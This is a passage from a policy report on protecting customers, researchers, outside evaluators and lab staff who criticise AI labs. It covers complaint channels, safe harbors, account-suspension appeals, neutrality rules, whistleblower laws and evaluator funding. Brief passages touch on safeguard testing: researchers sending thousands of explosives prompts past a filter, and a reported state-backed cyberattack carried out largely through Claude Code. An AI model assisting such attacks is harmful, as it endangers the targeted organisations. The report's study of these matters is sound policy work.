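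In Europe, customers can at least complain to a regulator. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* reports that the AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act, has opened a general complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The act requires model providers to give those companies information about their models, so a customer that doesn't receive it has a clear legal complaint, but one whose model misreads invoices may not. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the general tool covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those inside very large platforms and search engines. Someone could use it to complain about ChatGPT, but usually not about a startup's legal tool that runs on an OpenAI model.

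Confidentiality helps some people come forward, but not everyone. Most British supermarket suppliers say they would report a problem to a regulator that must protect their identity, but fear is the main reason the others give for holding back. AI customers are also harder to protect because labs may keep records of what each account sends. If a complaint includes the 40 prompts that produced a dangerous answer, the lab can search for the account that sent them. A regulator could avoid this by repeating the test from its own account, usually for a few dollars, before contacting the lab.

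### Safe harbors and data access for researchers

Under the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, labs would promise not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules, such as reporting the flaws they find. Universities or other trusted bodies, rather than labs, would vet researchers for access, and researchers could appeal if they lost their accounts.

The case for the legal promise rests mostly on individual accounts of fear, such as that of Tim Boucher, who stopped testing image generators when he learned about American copyright law. Nobody seems to have measured whether a promise brings such research back. Researchers could try by comparing OpenAI, which widened its promise to cover some safety research in January 2024, with Anthropic, which did not do so at the same time. They could count published attacks on each company's models before and after that month. If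 attacks on OpenAI's models rose much faster, the wider promise may have helped, though researchers would have to allow for changes in the models' popularity and for the months it takes to publish a paper.

Computer security has a longer history of such promises. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies could still sue researchers or close their accounts, and state prosecutors could still bring charges.

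Protection from losing their accounts would probably matter more to AI researchers than protection from lawsuits. Suppose a university team sends a model 5,000 prompts about explosives and a filter flags them. The lab could pause that experiment, ask the university to confirm it, and leave the rest of the team's access alone. Labs worry that criminals would pose as researchers or steal their accounts, but a safe harbor doesn't require a lab to let its model give anyone dangerous answers. The lab can keep every safeguard on and promise only that vetted researchers won't lose their accounts for testing the safeguards.

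One drawback of vetting is that it favours people with institutional backing. Boucher and the artist Reid Southen both found real problems, but a scheme for academics only would not have protected them, because neither was working for a university.

For social media, EU law makes some data access a legal requirement rather than a company promise. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides on each request, so a company can't reserve its data for researchers it likes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that researchers must show their request is necessary and proportionate, and that companies can propose other data that would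 serve the same purpose.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The decision came two years after the investigation opened, which is too long for a doctoral student to wait. Article 40 covers an AI product only if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine. Where it applies, it could help answer questions such as how often people ask a chatbot about suicide, which nobody outside the company can study well now. Chatbot conversations can be much more private than public posts, so researchers would probably have to work in a secure environment where they couldn't copy the text.

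### Suspensions and appeals

A critic who loses access needs to know why, and needs access restored quickly if the lab has made a mistake. The EU's 2019 law on online platforms introduced rules of this kind for marketplaces and app stores. A platform that suspended a business had to give reasons by the time the suspension began, and usually had to give 30 days' notice before closing an account.

Labs have a strong case against applying the notice period to suspected misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. Thirty days' notice would have given the hackers another month of access. Even an hour's warning would let an attacker copy stolen data or move to another account, and an attacker could use a detailed explanation to avoid detection next time.

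These arguments justify suspending an account before explaining why, but they don't justify leaving an innocent customer without an explanation for weeks, or cutting off a customer for commercial reasons with a few days' notice. Nobody accused Windsurf of an attack, so a month's notice would have endangered no one. A sensible rule would let labs act immediately on suspected misuse but require them to give a specific reason within two working days. For all other cutoffs, it would require 30 days' notice. The reason should be specific enough for the customer to answer, such as "Requests from this account on Tuesday appeared to involve malware" rather than "suspicious activity".

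Anthropic could afford a proper appeals process in which a person reviews each case. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 100,000 hours, which is the work of roughly 100 full-time reviewers over those six months. The lab could start with appeals from business customers and vetted researchers, which would require far fewer reviewers. It granted about a tenth of the appeals, so mistakes are common enough to make the reviews worthwhile.

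A better appeals process should reduce the harm from losing access by shortening the loss. It would also make retaliation easier to detect, because the lab would have to give a reason that an outsider could later check against its records. There is no direct evidence that better appeals make critics less afraid.

### AI neutrality

The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted would bar labs from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, rate limits, reliability or access to particular model versions. It would also bar labs from charging customers for switching or for using several models, and from using a customer's private business information to compete with it. Labs could still offer tiers of service at different prices if the differences were reasonable.

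The rule is meant to protect competition, but it could protect critics too. Two bookkeeping companies that buy the same service in the same quantities are surely similarly situated, even if one of them has published an article criticizing the lab. If the lab gave the critic slower service, it would need a reason other than the article, and a court could examine that reason. The rule would also make it cheaper for customers to buy from several labs, which would directly reduce their dependence on any one of them.

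The evidence that labs discriminate between customers is reasonably good, since Anthropic cut off Windsurf and publicly explained why. The evidence that they discriminate against critics is much weaker, and nobody has tested whether a neutrality rule would make customers speak more freely. Even under such a rule, a customer that suspected secret throttling would have to prove it. Ramzanali and Rajan would require labs to publish their rules on refusing and prioritising service, but not each customer's actual response times. Regular access to those times would help a regulator more than the published rules would.

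Their draft would also require labs to publish every price and discount. That would help a critic show that a competitor got a better deal. But it could raise prices for everyone, because three dominant labs could watch each other's discounts and stop competing on price. This happened in Denmark after 1993, when the competition authority began publishing the prices concrete makers actually charged. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose 15 to 20 percent within a year. Labs could report discounts confidentially to a regulator instead.

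Early access is another difficulty, because labs that had to offer every model version to all similar customers at once couldn't release a dangerous model gradually. Ramzanali and Rajan intend exceptions for security and misuse, but their sample text needs correcting. It provides that the law does not require a lab to protect against malicious activity, when it should provide that the law does not prevent a lab from doing so.

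Congress could pass the rule, the Federal Trade Commission could try to adopt it under its existing powers, courts could impose it in antitrust cases, or labs could accept it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a law because a new FTC rule would be challenged in court, antitrust cases take years, and labs have little reason to volunteer.

### Whistleblower laws

Employees often know about a lab's problems before customers do, and they can have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

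California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects any employee of a frontier model developer who reports a breach of the law. It also protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (January 2026 wording, published by FindLaw) who report a catastrophic danger, even if the lab has broken no law. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies.

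An employee who qualifies has a good legal position. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The text published by Counsel Stack (2025) also lets courts order temporary relief and directs them to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. Large labs must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. State fines are capped at $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a large lab, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that an employee can also sue for damages.

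California's special protection for safety staff covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate, but not reports to an outside evaluator. So even if Tomek Korbak's job at OpenAI qualified him for this protection, telling METR about a danger would not by itself have counted as a protected report. California could fix this by extending the protection to reports made to evaluators the lab has invited, perhaps with limits on which secrets staff may share.

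The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress that was still a proposal in August 2026, would protect independent contractors as well as current and former employees. A person who won a case could get their job back, along with double back pay and legal costs, and no contract could waive these rights.

That bill has a gap in its coverage of outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, but an evaluator's staff work for the evaluator, not the lab, and METR doesn't take the labs' money. The bill would so give a freelance tester paid by Anthropic more protection than a METR researcher who sees the same problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want to cover any person or organisation to whom a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written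 agreement. Read literally, their proposal would include some customers with early access to a model, but not ordinary API customers.

Definitions like these have affected whistleblower cases before. Gitau and colleagues note that the US Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. It dismissed many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress widened the law in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees.

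The EU protects a wider group. Its whistleblower directive covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, trainees and anyone working under a lab's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers (European Union, 2024). Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that act (DATUREX, *Art. 87 AI Act*). Protection against retaliation for such reports began on August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in implementing it.

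The directive doesn't name customers. An engineer at a company that buys Claude could argue that she learned of a breach through her work, but a court might not agree. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advises that protection also depends on having a contract under EU law, which a METR researcher in California presumably doesn't have. That researcher could still use the anonymous inbox described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which is open to people professionally connected to an AI provider.

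| Who reports the problem | SB 53, California | EU directive with the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employees | Yes, with extra protection for some safety staff | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers' staff | No | Yes | No |
| Business customers | No | Not named, so uncertain | No |
| Outside evaluators' staff | No | Probably, if EU law governs their contracts | Probably not |

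Studies of corporate fraud suggest that legal protection alone leaves many employees afraid to speak up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said they had been fired, forced out or moved to different duties. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where they could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, but only 14 percent elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap suggests that a reward may encourage more employees to come forward than a promise of reinstatement does. AI safety failures usually don't lead to the recovery of any money, so a reward for reporting them would have to come from fines.

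Labs reasonably worry that an evaluator could copy trade secrets from their research and then claim to be a whistleblower. The federal bill limits this risk because it protects reports to managers, law enforcement, regulators and Congress, but not to the press or a rival. If Congress adopted the wider definition and labs responded by inviting fewer evaluators, the public might end up with less information.

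### Choosing and paying evaluators

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside scrutiny. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the duty as an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", so auditors will check whether a lab is meeting its legal duties but won't necessarily test its models for faults.

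A lab that dislikes a harsh audit will no longer be able to stop being audited, but it can apparently still hire a different auditor the next year. Gujarat's pollution audits had the same weakness before economists changed the system.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for state recognition as independent verification organisations if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Labs are not required to use one. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five such organisations, and companies that pass an assessment can use the result to support their defence in civil lawsuits. This makes a favourable finding more valuable, so it may increase the pressure on evaluators that companies choose themselves.

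Two federal proposals would make assessments compulsory. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would license evaluators through a federal AI centre and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. It also has a section on whistleblowers. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. Some people could therefore lose a state protection before knowing how well the federal one works.

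Licensing makes evaluators less dependent on labs but more dependent on officials. An agency that favoured a company could delay or withdraw the licence of an evaluator that criticised that company. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce this risk.

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from the lab more completely than any of these laws does. Under their scheme, labs would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would assign each evaluation to a qualified organisation, and the lab could object only to a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings, and keep a reserve for repeating tests. Evaluators could not sell consulting services to the companies they evaluate.

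This protection has the best evidence behind it. In Gujarat, a similar package greatly reduced false reports of compliance, though the experiment can't show which part of the package caused the reduction. The scheme for AI would copy only part of the Gujarat system, because it would assign evaluators by expertise instead of at random and would not pay accuracy bonuses. Its four authors are all affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two are also affiliated with the company Humane Intelligence, so they may have an interest in a larger market for evaluations.

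One of their precedents is also weaker than it looks. American companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Britain's financial regulator is a closer precedent, because it can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay.

Money should not be a serious obstacle. If four labs each needed three evaluations a year at $2 million apiece, and the fund repeated a fifth of the work, the total would be about $29 million. Anthropic alone took in about $35 billion over a recent twelve-month period. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger problem. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and lab staff often share friends, employers and ideas about which risks matter, and a new source of payment would not change that. An administrator with only three competent teams to choose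 from would also have trouble finding one that didn't hope to work with the lab again.

Limits on redaction protect the public's access to the results. Charnock and colleagues would let labs remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. Evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers when a cut affected the conclusions. METR's and Apollo's recent agreements already contain much of this. Even with such rules, readers can't see what a lab removed, and redactions took out most of the best evidence in METR's October report on Anthropic.

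Kalkar and colleagues propose a partial solution. A public oversight body would receive the full report, a neutral arbitrator would settle disputes about access, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding. A lab would then gain little by withholding records, because the evaluator could announce that it could not reach a conclusion. But labs would have to trust another organisation with their secrets, and a leak from that body could be worse than one from a single evaluator because it would hold reports on every lab.

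### What customers and researchers can do without new laws

A company can reduce its dependence on its own by buying from more than one lab, but it needs to test its product on the second lab's model as well as sign a contract. It could send 5 percent of its ordinary requests to the second lab every week and check the answers, to learn how much quality it would lose if it had to switch suddenly. Small companies may find even this too expensive, and the theory of exit suggests that some of them will leave quietly instead of criticising.

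Open-weight models give more protection, but they are somewhat lower in quality and take more staff time. Ramzanali and Rajan also caution that some of these models come with licences, which a developer could use to treat customers differently.

Large customers can negotiate protections into their contracts. One useful term would bar the lab from suspending a customer, raising its prices or withdrawing its early access because the customer made an accurate public statement or a report to an authority. Another would require 30 days' notice of any suspension, except in a security emergency. OpenAI has already accepted limits on suspension in its terms for US government agencies, so it can evidently operate under them. A startup spending $5,000 a month is unlikely to get the same terms unless a trade association negotiates for all its members.

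When customers criticise a lab in a joint statement, no company has to go first and the lab can't easily punish them all. Suppose a customer criticising a lab alone faces a 2 percent chance of losing $3 million, and the lab would punish only one critic however many there were. If 50 customers sign the same statement, each one's chance of being punished falls to 0.04 percent, and its expected loss falls from $60,000 to $1,200. A trade association could collect the signatures in confidence and publish them only when it had 50, so nobody would be exposed if too few signed.

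People in this field have been willing to sign public letters. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public, and hundreds of researchers supported the proposed safe harbor. These examples don't show how a lab would treat a group of paying customers who did the same. Companies can generally criticise a supplier together, but they need legal advice before taking other joint action, because competitors that agree to stop buying until prices fall may break antitrust law. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until their fees rose.

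### Which protections help which critics

The table includes both existing rules and proposals. "Partly" means a protection covers only some members of a group, or would need changes to cover them.

| Protection | Customers | Researchers | Evaluators | What it changes | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Review Fairness Act | Partly, mainly individuals | Partly, with personal accounts | No | Voids bans on reviews | Fair, from database benchmarks |
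| Digital Markets Act, Article 5(6) | Not for AI models at present | No | No | Makes punishment for complaints riskier | Weak, one related case |
| Confidential complaint channels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hides the critic's identity | Fair, from supermarket suppliers |
| Safe harbor | Partly, if they do safety research | Yes | Partly, for uninvited tests | Reduces fear of lawsuits and bans | Weak, mostly individual accounts |
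| Digital Services Act data access | No | Yes, on very large platforms | Partly, if they qualify as researchers | Ends the company's choice of researcher | Some enforcement, but slow |
| Notice, reasons and appeals | Yes | Yes | Partly, for ordinary accounts | Shortens losses and exposes false reasons | Indirect, from successful appeals |
| AI neutrality | Yes | Partly, as paying users | No | Limits selective punishment | Untested for critics |
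| Whistleblower laws | Mostly no | Mostly no | Partly in the EU, and in the US only with changes | Gives people a remedy for retaliation | Mixed, from corporate fraud |
| Compulsory audits | No | No | Yes | Stops labs from ending audits altogether | Weak if labs choose the auditor |
| Pooled funding and outside assignment | No | No | Yes | Ends the lab's control over pay and selection | Strongest, though from another industry |
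| Limits on redaction | No | No | Yes | Gets more findings to the public | Fair, from recent METR reports |
| Multi-sourcing and open-weight models | Yes | Partly | No, for unreleased models | Reduces the harm from losing access | Sound in theory, little direct evidence |
| Negotiated contract terms | Yes, mainly large ones | Rarely | Yes | Limits what the lab may do | Some terms exist, effects unmeasured |
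| Joint statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spreads the risk of punishment | Examples exist, effects unmeasured |
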